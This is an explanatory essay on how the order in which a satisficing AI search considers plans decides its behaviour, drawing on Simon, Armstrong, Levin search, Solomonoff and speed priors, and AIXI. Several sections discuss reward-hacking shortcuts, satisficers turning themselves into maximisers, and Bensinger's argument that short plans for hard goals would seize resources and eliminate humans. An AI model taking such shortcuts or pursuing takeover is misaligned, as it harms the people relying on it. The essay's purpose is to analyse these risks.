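# How the order in which AI agents consider plans decides what they do

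## What it means to stop at the first acceptable plan

Many AI systems decide what to do by search. A program that repairs software, proves theorems or plans delivery routes generates candidate answers, checks them, and acts on one that passes. There are usually far too many candidates to check them all, so the program often stops at the first one that reaches a threshold for being good enough. Economists and computer scientists call any agent that works this way, human or machine, a satisficer. Its choice therefore depends on which acceptable plan its search finds first. A maximiser, by contrast, compares all available plans and takes the highest-scoring one.

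Suppose a smoke alarm on a landing is chirping because its battery is low. The householder asks a lodger to make it stop, and the lodger will treat the job as done once the landing has been quiet for five minutes. The lodger could fit a new battery, remove the old one without replacing it, or carry the whole alarm to the shed. Each of these is a *plan*, meaning a sequence of actions the agent could carry out (or, for a machine, a program or text that specifies one). The five quiet minutes are the *acceptance test*, the check that decides whether a plan is good enough to stop at. All three plans pass the test, so they are *passing plans*. Only fitting a new battery is an *intended solution*, a passing plan that does what the householder wanted. The other two are *shortcuts*, because they pass the test but leave the house without a working alarm. When an AI system gets a high score through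 a shortcut, researchers call this *reward hacking*.

The plan the lodger carries out depends on the *proposal order*, the order in which candidate plans come up for testing. Two lodgers who both want the noise to stop and apply the same test can therefore act differently. One thinks first of the drawer where the batteries are and fits a new one, while the other thinks first of the alarm's hatch, pulls out the old battery, hears nothing for five minutes, and goes back to bed.

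### Simon's satisficer

The economist Herbert Simon set out the idea in the 1950s as a replacement for "economic man", a decision-maker who knows the options, can rank every outcome and works out which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that anyone performs these computations in a choice of any complexity. He proposed instead a pay-off with as few as two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might set $15,000 as an acceptable price and treat everything above it alike. A rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but one of Simon's answers was that the seller may never face the two offers together, because offers arrive one after another and the seller has to accept or refuse each before the next comes in. In 1956 Simon named the procedure satisficing.

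Stopping at the first acceptable plan is attractive because it saves computation. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions, where eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and examined fewer than 100. A player using this method needs to find a good move but doesn't have to work out whether it is the best.

Simon also noticed that when several lines of play would force checkmate, an observer will struggle to predict which one a chess player will choose. The player generally plays the first such line they find, without worrying whether another would work too, and there is "no theory that predicts the order" in which the player examines them. The house sale doesn't have this problem because the offers arrive from the market in a definite order, whereas a chess player, like a program that generates its own candidates, has to think up the sequence.

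### What the threshold leaves open

Sixty years later, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong found the same gap while thinking about machines. People tend to picture a satisficer as an agent that makes the least effort needed to meet its goal and leaves the rest of the world alone. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) objected that the definition of a satisficer also allows many pathological behaviours.

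Armstrong describes an agent that values paperclips and has to reach an expected utility of 0.5 (expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The agent can reach this within a minute by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. But it could also wait to press the button until a second machine, built for the purpose, had turned the whole universe into cream cheese. It could rewrite its own code to become a maximiser of paperclips, or of almost anything else, provided that the altered agent still pressed the button. It could write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, force people on the internet to devise creative ways of pressing the button, and use the best of them. All of these plans reach 0.5. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer's behaviour is underdefined, and that designers who want it to have little impact must deliberately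 build in that requirement.

This was a shift from an argument made four years earlier. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that a maximiser of some utility U gets at least as much expected U as a satisficer would in the same position. So if a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the strategy. Armstrong added that self-modification is the easier route when the strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple. The inequality shows only that self-modification would meet the threshold. The claim that the agent would actually choose it because it is easy relies on a guess that the agent's search reaches easy plans early. A commenter on the post raised this issue by asking what happens when a satisficer has two ways to satisfy its goal,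 and suggested that a good enough answer might make a safe satisficer possible.

The most useful answer came in a reply to the 2015 post, from a commenter writing as Vaniver. As the reply to Armstrong lays it out, a fully specified satisficer has three parts:

- a score u(x), which measures how desirable a plan x is;
- a threshold u₀, such that the search ends when it finds a plan with u(x) ≥ u₀;
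- a proposal sequence (xₜ), which gives the plan that the agent considers at step t.

The agent returns the first plan xₜ for which u(xₜ) ≥ u₀. Anyone who knows the order of the plans, the function u and the threshold u₀ can work out which plan that is.

The score u and the threshold u₀ determine which plans are acceptable, namely those that score at least u₀. They don't determine which acceptable plan the agent returns, unless there is only one. The agent returns the first acceptable plan it considers, so moving any acceptable plan to the front of the sequence makes the agent return that plan. An agent with forty acceptable plans therefore has forty possible behaviours, all with the same u and u₀. The positions of unacceptable plans don't affect the outcome, as long as the agent has time to get past them.

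Vaniver gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at the right level of light. Suppose it is a bright afternoon and the test checks only whether the room has stopped being too bright. The agent could pass by drawing the curtains, launching a satellite to block the sun, or launching a mission to destroy the sun. If it considered these three plans in random order and took the first, it would destroy the sun one time in three. Vaniver's "well-behaved" satisficer instead considers plans roughly in order of increasing effort and side effects. This proposal has its own difficulties, but under it the agent would consider the curtains very early and would almost certainly stop before it reached the plan to destroy the sun.

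"Almost certainly" assumes that the curtains work. If they jam, drawing them no longer passes, and the agent moves down its list. With only these three plans available, it next reaches the satellite. The same agent, considering plans in the same order, can therefore be harmless on an easy task but choose something drastic on a hard one, where the mild plans have all failed.

Another reply to Armstrong questioned the assumption that disturbing the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips took nearly the same effort with or without killing everyone, the satisficer might go with "whatever showed up first". Ranking plans by effort alone would then give little protection.

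Armstrong responded that the post had used "satisficer" informally, for an agent that pursues a goal without making huge changes to the world. In the standard notation, this agent's threshold would change with the facts, such as how easy the goal is to achieve. Simon similarly thought that people raise their threshold when they find satisfactory options easily and lower it when they struggle. He expected this to bring the choice close to a unique one, because fewer options meet a higher threshold. That may happen on easy tasks, but on hard ones the threshold falls and P grows, so more plans become eligible, including shortcuts. In either case, the moving threshold doesn't determine which eligible plan the agent considers first.

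### When the order changes the outcome

If an agent scores every plan and one plan scores strictly highest, the agent returns that plan whatever the order. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) studied rules that pick one option from every list, rather than from an unordered set. They focused on rules with a consistency property: splitting a list in two, picking a winner from each part and then picking between the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They proved that every such rule amounts to maximising some preference and settling ties by position, in favour of either the first or the last of the tied options. Such a rule makes the same choice however the list is reordered only if the preference is strict, meaning that no two options tie.

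Satisficing belongs to this family. Its preference has only two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, so all the passing plans tie and the agent takes the first one it considers. In 2011, several readers objected to Armstrong that a satisficer is itself a maximiser. One of them, in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, proposed a new utility worth 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, which the satisficer maximises. This redescription is legitimate, but the agent's choice still depends on order, because every passing plan ties for best and something has to break the tie.

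Order can change what a search returns under any of four conditions.

**Stopping early.** This is the satisficer's case. The agent never looks at the plans that come after the first pass.

An agent may intend to compare plans but run out of time. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) models a chooser with a ranking, a threshold and a number k of options that it can examine. The chooser takes the first option at or above the threshold. If none of the first k reaches the threshold, it takes the best of them. It can't choose the option in position k + 1, however good that option is. In a small survey, Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 people to imagine editing a law journal with one remaining slot, seven recommended papers and time to read only three. The papers were arbitrarily numbered from 1 to 7. About 79% said they would read paper 1, only 14% said they would read paper 5, and 39% chose exactly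 the first three. If paper 5 were the best, about 86% of these people would not read it, even if they judged the papers they did read perfectly.

A search may prune candidates, discarding them before it has tested them fully, often because their first steps look poor. This does no harm if the search discards only plans it can prove are worse than one it has already found. But most practical pruning relies on estimates, so whether a plan survives can depend on what the search was comparing it with at the time.

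Even an agent that scores every plan and picks the best needs a rule for choosing between plans that tie for the top score, and a natural rule is to keep the first one found. Ties are common when the test is coarse. If the score is the number of checks passed out of ten, every plan that passes all ten has the same score, whatever else it does.

Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, modelled a chooser as a simple machine that reads a list one item at a time, and measured a rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs. A maximiser has to remember the best option so far, which takes nearly as many states as there are options, while a satisficer only has to record whether it has found a satisfactory option yet. Salant proved that any rule that needs fewer states than maximisation makes choices that depend on the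 order of the list.

The theorem is about memory, which is seldom the obstacle for computers, since keeping track of the best among a million plans takes about twenty bits. Generating and scoring the million plans is harder, and Salant leaves that work out of the measure. So the theorem doesn't show that software's choices must depend on order. The more practical reason to expect them to is that a capable agent usually has far more plans open to it than it can test.

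### Order as a safety property

Two search procedures might return different plans that are equally harmless, as when one lodger fits an alkaline battery and another a lithium one. To test whether order matters for safety, we can call order a safety property of a task if two searchers with the same available plans, score and threshold, but different proposal orders, return plans that differ in harm.

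Whenever P contains plans that differ in harm, a satisficer with enough time will do more harm under some orders than under others. The smoke alarm is an example. If the lodger also had to press the alarm's test button and hear it sound, taking out the battery would fail, and so would putting the alarm in the shed if the test had to be done on the landing. Every passing plan would then leave the house with a working alarm, and the order would matter much less. A good test and a good search order can therefore partly substitute for each other. The more shortcuts the test lets through, the more the outcome depends on which passing plan the agent considers first.

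Showing that some imaginable order produces harm is a weak finding, since an adversary could always put the worst passing plan first. A more useful question is how much harm results from the orders that real search procedures produce. An experimenter could test this by holding the task, the available plans, the test and the budget fixed, changing only the order, and comparing the harm. A random shuffle is a convenient baseline because its chance of returning a harmful plan equals the share of passing plans that are harmful. An order that returns harmful plans more often than this makes matters worse, and one that returns them less often gives some protection. The claim that order matters would fail in practice if nearly all passing plans were about equally harmful, or if the procedures people actually use all arrived at the same kind of plan. Clean comparisons are difficult because changing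 the search method or the model usually changes which plans the agent can reach, as well as their order.

The definition is also silent on whether shortcuts tend to come up before intended solutions. That is a separate claim, and a stronger one.

Neither an agent's goal nor its test for an acceptable plan reveals the order in which it considers plans. Airline booking is an example from before modern AI. Salant recounts that in 1981 an internal study at American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time, and a flight from somewhere on the first screen almost 92% of the time. American owned the largest electronic booking system and United the second largest. Smaller airlines alleged that the two were manipulating the order of the listings, and the US government later regulated the display. The 53% doesn't show how many travel agents would have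 picked the same flight from further down, since the top flight may often have been a good one. But the airlines evidently thought the position was worth fighting over, and a passenger could have known exactly what the travel agent was looking for in a flight without knowing anything about the order of the listings.

An AI developer can be in the passenger's position. The goal and the test are usually written down, so a reviewer can try to work out which plans would pass. The order in which the agent considers plans comes from the search code, or from what a trained model tends to try first. A log that records only "test passed" will have the same entry for the curtains as for the satellite.

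## Shortest-first search and simplicity priors

The easiest order to program is shortest first. Suppose every plan is a program written as a string of 0s and 1s, and its description length is the number of bits in the string. The search tries the two one-bit strings, then the four two-bit strings, and so on, taking strings of equal length in alphabetical order. It runs each string as a program, applies the acceptance test to the result, and stops at the first string whose result passes.

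Take a school that needs a timetable. Its test checks that every class has a teacher and that no teacher is in two rooms at once, but the person who wrote the test forgot about lunch. Say that only two programs of 40 bits or fewer pass. The first is 25 bits long. It goes through all possible timetables in alphabetical order and prints the first one that the test accepts, which happens to leave three teachers working from nine until four without a break. The second is 40 bits long and builds the timetable around lunch. The 25-bit program is a shortcut and the 40-bit program is the intended solution. (Real programs would be much longer, but small numbers keep the arithmetic readable.)

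There are 2²⁶ − 2 strings of 25 bits or fewer, so the search finds the shortcut and stops within about 67 million tries. To reach the intended solution, it would first have to try every string of up to 39 bits, about 1.1 trillion of them. The size of the gap doesn't affect the outcome, since even a 39-bit shortcut would have come before the intended solution.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a shortest-first search that returns the first program that agrees with a set of training examples. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters.

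In return, the search needs few examples. If some program of L characters, from an alphabet of size A, computes the right answers, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program that the search returns has an error rate on new cases of at most

(L log A + log(2L²/δ)) / m,

where m is the number of examples. For ten characters, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5.7%. There are relatively few short programs, so a wrong one is unlikely to agree with many examples by luck. That is a good reason to try short programs first, but it protects only against luck. The bound assumes that the examples come from the same source as the new cases and that their answers are the wanted ones. Running the school's test a thousand times would still let the shortcut through, because the test never looks at lunch.

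### From an order to a weighting

Another way to use description length is to give each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. This is the chance that a series of fair coin flips would spell out the program. (For the weights to add up to no more than 1, no complete program may be the beginning of another.) Each extra bit halves the weight. The shortcut has a weight of 2⁻²⁵ and the intended solution 2⁻⁴⁰, so the shortcut outweighs it by 2¹⁵, or 32,768 to one. A search that proposed programs by flipping coins would find the intended solution first about once in 32,769 runs, while strict enumeration would always find the shortcut first.

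A plan's weight also depends on how many programs express it. If 32,768 different 40-bit programs all built the timetable around lunch, their combined weight would be 2¹⁵ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁵, the same as the shortcut's. The coin-flipping search would then be as likely to find one of them first as to find the shortcut first, but a shortest-first search would still return the shortcut.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hutter (2007) points out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a string of 32 repetitions of "01" has a short description. A random-looking string of the same length may have no description shorter than itself. If x is a plan written out in full, K(x) is the length at which a shortest-first search would first find a program that prints it.

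The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed this measure in 1965. A year earlier Ray Solomonoff had published a closely related idea, which he wanted for prediction. *Solomonoff's prior* gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. The shortest programs dominate the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). To predict the next symbol in a sequence, one compares the values of M for the possible continuations. Any weighting that favours shorter descriptions in this way is a *simplicity prior*.

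Solomonoff's prior keeps every program that fits the data, not just the first one found, and lets each contribute according to its weight. *The program is still there* (2026) describes a small working version for sequences, in which every program the search finds that reproduces all the observed terms votes on the missing ones with weight 2^(−ℓ). Voting would still favor the shortcut in the teachers' lunch example, because the shortcut has 32,768 times the weight of the intended solution.

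It is also unclear how much of the prior's success comes from favouring short programs. Its predictions converge to the right ones on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, attributes this convergence to the prior giving some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class. One can define the same family of predictors without giving description length a special role, so Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, adds anything to the account. The convergence result therefore gives no reason to think that the shortest passing plan is the intended one.

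### Counting running time

A shortest-first search that runs each program until it finishes will get stuck, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all in advance.

The standard remedy goes back to a two-page paper by Leonid Levin, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), about problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. Levin stated that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, apart from a constant factor and a modest added term, but he didn't spell the algorithm out.

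Later authors describe *Levin search* in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of length ℓ ≤ i for 2^(i−ℓ) steps and checks the output. In phase 10, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. If nothing passes, phase 11 starts again with twice as many steps for each program. If a program never finishes, the search moves on when its steps run out. According to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search halts once it has produced and verified one solution, which makes it a satisficer.

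Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) explain in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that, in Levin search, a program of length ℓ bits that needs t steps finishes by phase i exactly when ℓ + log₂ t ≤ i. Levin search therefore orders programs by length plus the logarithm of running time, so one extra bit of length delays a program as much as doubling its running time. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that also counts the time spent testing a result, so results that take longer to check come later in the order.

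In 2000 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same phases to define a prior. *The New AI* introduces this *speed prior* as a measure based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. The prior gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i) and each program that finishes in that phase a further factor of 2^(−ℓ). A program first finishes in a phase close to ℓ + log₂ t, so its total weight is 2^(−2ℓ)/t, up to a constant factor, and length counts twice. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant with weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, in which length counts once, as in Levin search.

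In the timetable example, suppose the shortcut takes 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, because it goes through so many timetables, while the intended solution takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

| Rule | Shortcut (25 bits, 2³⁰ steps) | Intended solution (40 bits, 2¹⁰ steps) | Which comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, 2^(−ℓ) | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | Shortcut, by 2¹⁵ |
| Levin search | found in phase 55 | found in phase 50 | Intended solution, by five phases |
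| Speed prior, 2^(−2ℓ)/t | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁰ | Shortcut, by 2¹⁰ |
| Variant, 2^(−ℓ)/t | 2⁻⁵⁵ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | Intended solution, by 2⁵ |

Counting time reverses the order in Levin search and in the variant. Schmidhuber's own prior still favours the shortcut, and would stop favouring it only if the shortcut took more than 2⁴⁰ steps.

The reversal depends on the shortcut being slow. A shortcut that just printed last year's timetable, which also had no lunch breaks, would be both short and quick, so counting time would favor it even more.

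Levin search is also very slow. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025), which extends the theory to agents built on language models, bounds its running time at 2^ℓ times that of the best solver for the task, where ℓ is that solver's description length. For the 40-bit solution, this allows 2⁵⁰ steps, about a quadrillion, to find a program that runs in 1,024. More practical variants include Levin tree search, which scores the branches of a search tree in a similar way. Achille and Soatto also discuss Solomonoff's observation that experience makes search faster, because a solver that can reuse parts of old solutions can describe new ones in fewer bits. Experience would then also change the search order. A solver that had spent a year fitting timetables around lunch might describe that routine in very few bits and so try it earlier.

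### The constant in the invariance theorem

A program's length depends on the language it is in, and the *invariance theorem* limits by how much. Take two general-purpose languages, A and B, and write an interpreter for B in A, meaning an A program that reads B programs and carries them out. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program. So for every string x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

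where c is the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for A written in B gives the same inequality in the other direction, with its own constant. Neither constant depends on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) takes Lisp and Python as an example and concludes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, it hardly matters to a string whose shortest program takes a billion.

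A search that stops at the first program that passes usually works with programs much shorter than an interpreter. A trillion tries can't cover all the strings of up to 39 bits, and a practical interpreter is far longer than that. If one plan is shorter than another in language A, the theorem guarantees the same order in B only when the gap between the plans is larger than the combined length of the two interpreters. The gap in the timetable example is 15 bits, less than two characters of ordinary text, which is far too small for that guarantee.

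We can easily build a language that reverses the order. In language B, the one-bit program 0 means "build the timetable around lunch", and 1 followed by any program from language A means "run that program".

| Language | Shortcut | Intended solution | Found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 bits | 40 bits | Shortcut |
| B | 26 bits | 1 bit | Intended solution |

No program is more than one bit longer in B than in A, so B can still express everything that A can. The test and the rule of trying short programs first haven't changed, but the search now reaches the intended solution at once, and that solution outweighs the shortcut by 2²⁵ to one, or about 34 million to one. A designer could just as easily have given the one-bit name to the timetable with no lunch.

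Ordinary languages, not just rigged ones like Language B, make some programs much shorter than others. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay from the AI Alignment Forum, reports that programmers competing to write the shortest code have fitted Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, into 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The difference between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, so the weight of the same program changes by a factor of 2⁷²⁰, a number with 217 digits.

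The essay also invents a language called python^10, in which the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to call `exec`, a command that runs ordinary Python from quoted text. If python^10 had security restrictions that Python lacked, the shortest programs would all bypass them. A shortest-first search would find these programs first, even if nobody had asked for a way around the restrictions.

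Sterkenburg explains that the theorem's limits depend on whether the machines or the sequence is chosen first. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed before the machines are picked, the difference "can be literally anything". The second case applies to a search for a plan, because the search is for one particular task. The choice of machine affects the weights even more than the lengths. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that when complexities under two machines differ by up to c bits, the normalised weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a trillion when c is 20.

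### What an unlucky language can do to an agent

The best-known results on bad choices of language concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each one by a simplicity prior, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because it is a maximiser, the language affects its beliefs about the world, not the order in which it considers plans. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs two languages that make AIXI misbehave.

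In the first language, every program begins with a block of m random bits, where m is the number of steps in the agent's life. The language uses these bits to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all possible blocks, the agent's observations and rewards don't depend on its actions. Every course of action is therefore equally good, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

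The second language produces what Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions, such as "do nothing"), the language gives a very short description to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter weight this environment and the ordinary mixture of environments in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from the policy is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than ε from following it. Experience doesn't help, because the two possibilities predict the same observations for as long as the agent follows the policy.

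If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter also examined a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, again weighted by simplicity. Depending on the choice of language, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

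Some of the problem arises because AIXI has no separate drive to explore. In pure prediction, the invariance theorem still applies, and a change of language adds only a constant to the number of errors, because the data keep arriving whatever the predictor believes. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can reduce the problem for agents too, but it means trying actions that are probably very harmful. A satisficer has a similar weakness, since it may never find out about a better plan if that plan has a long description in its language.

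The obvious repair is to choose a sensible language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal reference machine on which the other machines that matter have short interpreters, so that the choice makes little difference. Leike and Hutter had considered a similar rule and objected that it only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Such a rule might also fail to exclude the dogmatic language. By their figures, with ε at one in a thousand, the dogmatic language can run the reference language with a 10-bit interpreter. The interpreter in the other direction is about as long as descriptions of the reference machine, the policy and ε combined. For a policy as simple as "do nothing", both interpreters could be quite short and so satisfy the rule.

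Another option is to choose the language using data. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) spreads weight over all universal machines and shifts it towards those that predict a dataset well. The average excess error falls to zero as the dataset grows. However, Young also proves that the resulting class of predictors is identical to Solomonoff's original one, and the error on a finite dataset still depends on the initial weights. An agent with a single new task may have very little data to correct poor initial weights.

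### Three meanings of "simple"

So far, "simple" has meant short to describe. People also call a plan simple when it takes few steps or leaves most of the world as it was. Four ways to stop a dripping tap illustrate these meanings.

| Plan | Description | Steps | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut off the water to the whole street | Short | One | Large |
| Turn the valve to 73.44182917 degrees | Long, for its size | One | Small |
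| Tighten the tap by a hair and wait, until the dripping stops | Short | Possibly hundreds | Small |
| Take the tap apart as the manual directs and fit a new washer | Long | Dozens | Small |

Shutting off the street's water is simple in the first two senses but not the third. The hair's-breadth method is short to describe but slow to carry out, because a loop takes the same few words however often it repeats. More repetitions don't always require a longer description. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that a program that does something 2¹⁰ times may be shorter than one that does it 2⁹ − 1 times, because 1,024 is easier to specify in binary than 511.

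The number of steps in a plan depends on the choice of units, much as description length depends on the choice of language. "Ring the plumber" is one step for an agent with a phone and many for a robot that has to find one. Running time is a third measure, since a program may compute for a week and then recommend a single action. Papers don't always separate these measures. *Life, uh, Finds a Way* (Baranski and Tani, 2024) describes an agent that orders behaviours "according to simplicity and effectiveness" and tries them until one works. Its plans are sequences of waypoints through a space, so simplicity there is closer to having few steps than to having a short description. The agent also tests plans by physically carrying them out. In a maze, a failed plan only wastes time, but an agent that tested its plans for the tap this way could flood the kitchen before rejecting a plan. Researchers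 also use "simplicity bias" in a different sense, to describe which functions neural networks tend to learn in training.

Vaniver's satisficer considered the curtains before the satellite because it ordered plans by effort and side effects. A designer who replaced that order with shortest-first search, reasoning that both try simple things first, would lose the protection it gave. Some writers even claim that most short plans that succeed at a hard enough task would be lethal. The definition of description length doesn't settle whether short plans tend to have large effects. It counts the bits needed to write "shut off the water to the whole street", but not the households on the street.

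## Does a preference for short plans favour dangerous ones?

The claim that most short solutions to a hard enough task would be lethal rests on a thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023). Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in an existing formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. We know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a brain that runs on a computer). Bensinger expects that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

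He gives these reasons:

1. Emulating a brain is so hard that a plan which manages it will usually pick up a lot of knowledge and technology on the way, enough to do many other dangerous things.
2. The plan is more likely to work if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. Bensinger calls these *convergent instrumental strategies*, because they help with almost any goal.
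3. People depend on food, water, air and sunlight, which are resources, and they could build a rival AI, which makes them a threat.
4. Current machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans are more like random draws than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans.

The first three reasons concern the plans themselves and don't depend on what an AI wants. Bensinger therefore doesn't expect it to help much if an AI only recommends plans, because people would be carrying out the same ones.

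The first reason shows that a successful plan could kill everyone, but not that it would. One commenter on the post pointed out that the people who built the most destructive weapon in history checked beforehand that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The same commenter expected humans and slightly superhuman AIs, working together under the usual scientific reviews, to be about as safe as human science. Bensinger's button comes with no reviews, but the argument that a successful plan would kill everyone still depends on the resources and the threats.

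### How many lethal plans it would take

Another commenter on Bensinger's post couldn't see why lethal plans should dominate among plans that succeed. The commenter suggested that a takeover plan might be so robust that many minor variations on it also work, and that these outnumber the harmless plans. But a plan to take over the world may also take much longer to write down, in which case a simplicity prior would give it less weight.

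Suppose a harmless plan is 100 bits long and a lethal plan is 120. With the 2^(−length) weighting, the lethal plan has about a millionth of the harmless plan's weight. If every plan always works, 2²⁰ (1,048,576) different 120-bit lethal plans would together have the same weight as the one harmless plan. With ten million of them, drawing a lethal plan would be about 9.5 times as likely as drawing the harmless one.

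The plans may also differ in how often they work. The commenter thought this would matter only if somebody added the chance of success to the weighting, but conditioning on success does so automatically. By Bayes' rule, learning that the plan worked multiplies each plan's weight by its chance of working. If the harmless plan works with probability h, and there are N lethal plans that are d bits longer and work with probability k, the lethal ones come out ahead when

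N × k / h > 2^d.

| Extra length of the lethal plans | Number needed if all plans work equally often | Number needed if lethal plans always work and the harmless one works 1% of the time | Harmless plan's chance of working at which a single, infallible lethal plan draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 11 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 10,486 | about 1 in a million |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 billion | about 1 in a trillion |

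Greater reliability makes up for only a little extra length. If a harmless plan works one time in ten, a lethal plan that always works loses its advantage once it is more than 3.3 bits longer. But reliability can offset more length on harder tasks, such as emulating a brain, where a harmless plan might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of working. So Bensinger has good reason to restrict his claim to very hard goals.

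Finding a million variants is also harder than it seems. Twenty binary choices, such as which of two data centres to seize first, give 2²⁰ (about a million) versions of a takeover plan. But each choice takes a bit to write down, so every version is 20 bits longer than the original plan, and all the versions together have exactly the same weight as the original. A comment on *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* makes a similar point about dead code, which is code that does nothing. Any dead code that can be added to a short program can also be added to a long one, so the ratio between their total weights stays the same.

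Counting a plan's variants favours lethal plans only if they tolerate sloppy details better than harmless ones do. Suppose the first 100 bits of a plan commit it to a harmless approach, and random bits fill in the rest. If only one in 2²⁰ of the resulting plans works, the working versions have a total weight of 2⁻¹²⁰. A lethal approach that takes 120 bits to state, but works whatever the remaining bits are, has the same weight. An agent that has already seized most of the world's resources could plausibly succeed even if many later details of its plan were bad. How much better lethal plans tolerate bad details is an empirical question, and Bensinger offers no estimate.

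He says that the choice of language makes no difference, as long as the language already exists. A gap of 20 bits wouldn't be enough to guarantee this, because translating the plans into another language could easily reverse their order, as with the school timetables. For the result to hold in every existing language, the lethal plans would need to be much shorter than the others, or all the languages would have to share a bias in their favour.

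A strict shortest-first search ignores these counts, as it did with the timetables, and returns the 100-bit harmless plan if that plan passes the test. If the test requires a 90% chance of success and the harmless plan has a 10% chance, the search continues towards the lethal ones.

The commenter similarly concluded that if an AI picks the first plan that seems good enough, whether that plan is dangerous depends on the AI's *inductive biases*, the tendencies that lead it to one acceptable answer instead of another. The commenter called this "a purely empirical" matter and found it odd to be so confident about the danger in advance.

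### Short plans that build a planner

Another commenter on Bensinger's post agreed that short successful plans would be dangerous, but for a different reason. In their view, such a plan would probably be to run a strange program on a large computer cluster and follow its output, and the program would turn out to be a very powerful AI. The commenter called the space of short programs "cursed and malign" and thought it a poor guide to how AI will behave in practice. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation, because the plan still kills everyone.

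*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) presents a lightly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth asks us to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He thinks most of the plausible ones involve consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their outcomes, and acquiring resources. Shortness might matter because consequentialism takes far fewer bits to specify than human values do, so most of these plans would acquire resources in ways that people wouldn't like. Wentworth locates the danger in the difficulty of searching the list for a good plan, before any agent has chosen or done anything.

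A commenter, Dweomite, proposed a correction to Wentworth's claim, which was that it holds for most *simple* plans that are likely to work. For any plan to build a powerful planner and give it the problem, there is a longer plan that lists the steps the planner would have taken. Dweomite suggested that the hard problems might be exactly the ones where writing out the steps makes the plan much longer.

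Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained that a complete plan for a series of biology experiments is long because it must include a response to every possible result. With 30 experiments and two possible results each, the plan has about a billion branches. "Do some science and digest the actual results" is much shorter, but somebody or something has to digest them. Soares described reasoners as a way of compressing plans.

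The 25-bit timetable program was short for the same reason. It described a search for a timetable instead of the timetable itself. A short plan for a hard task may likewise leave the important choices to a second search, with its own test and order. The first search would then pass a plan without determining what anyone will do.

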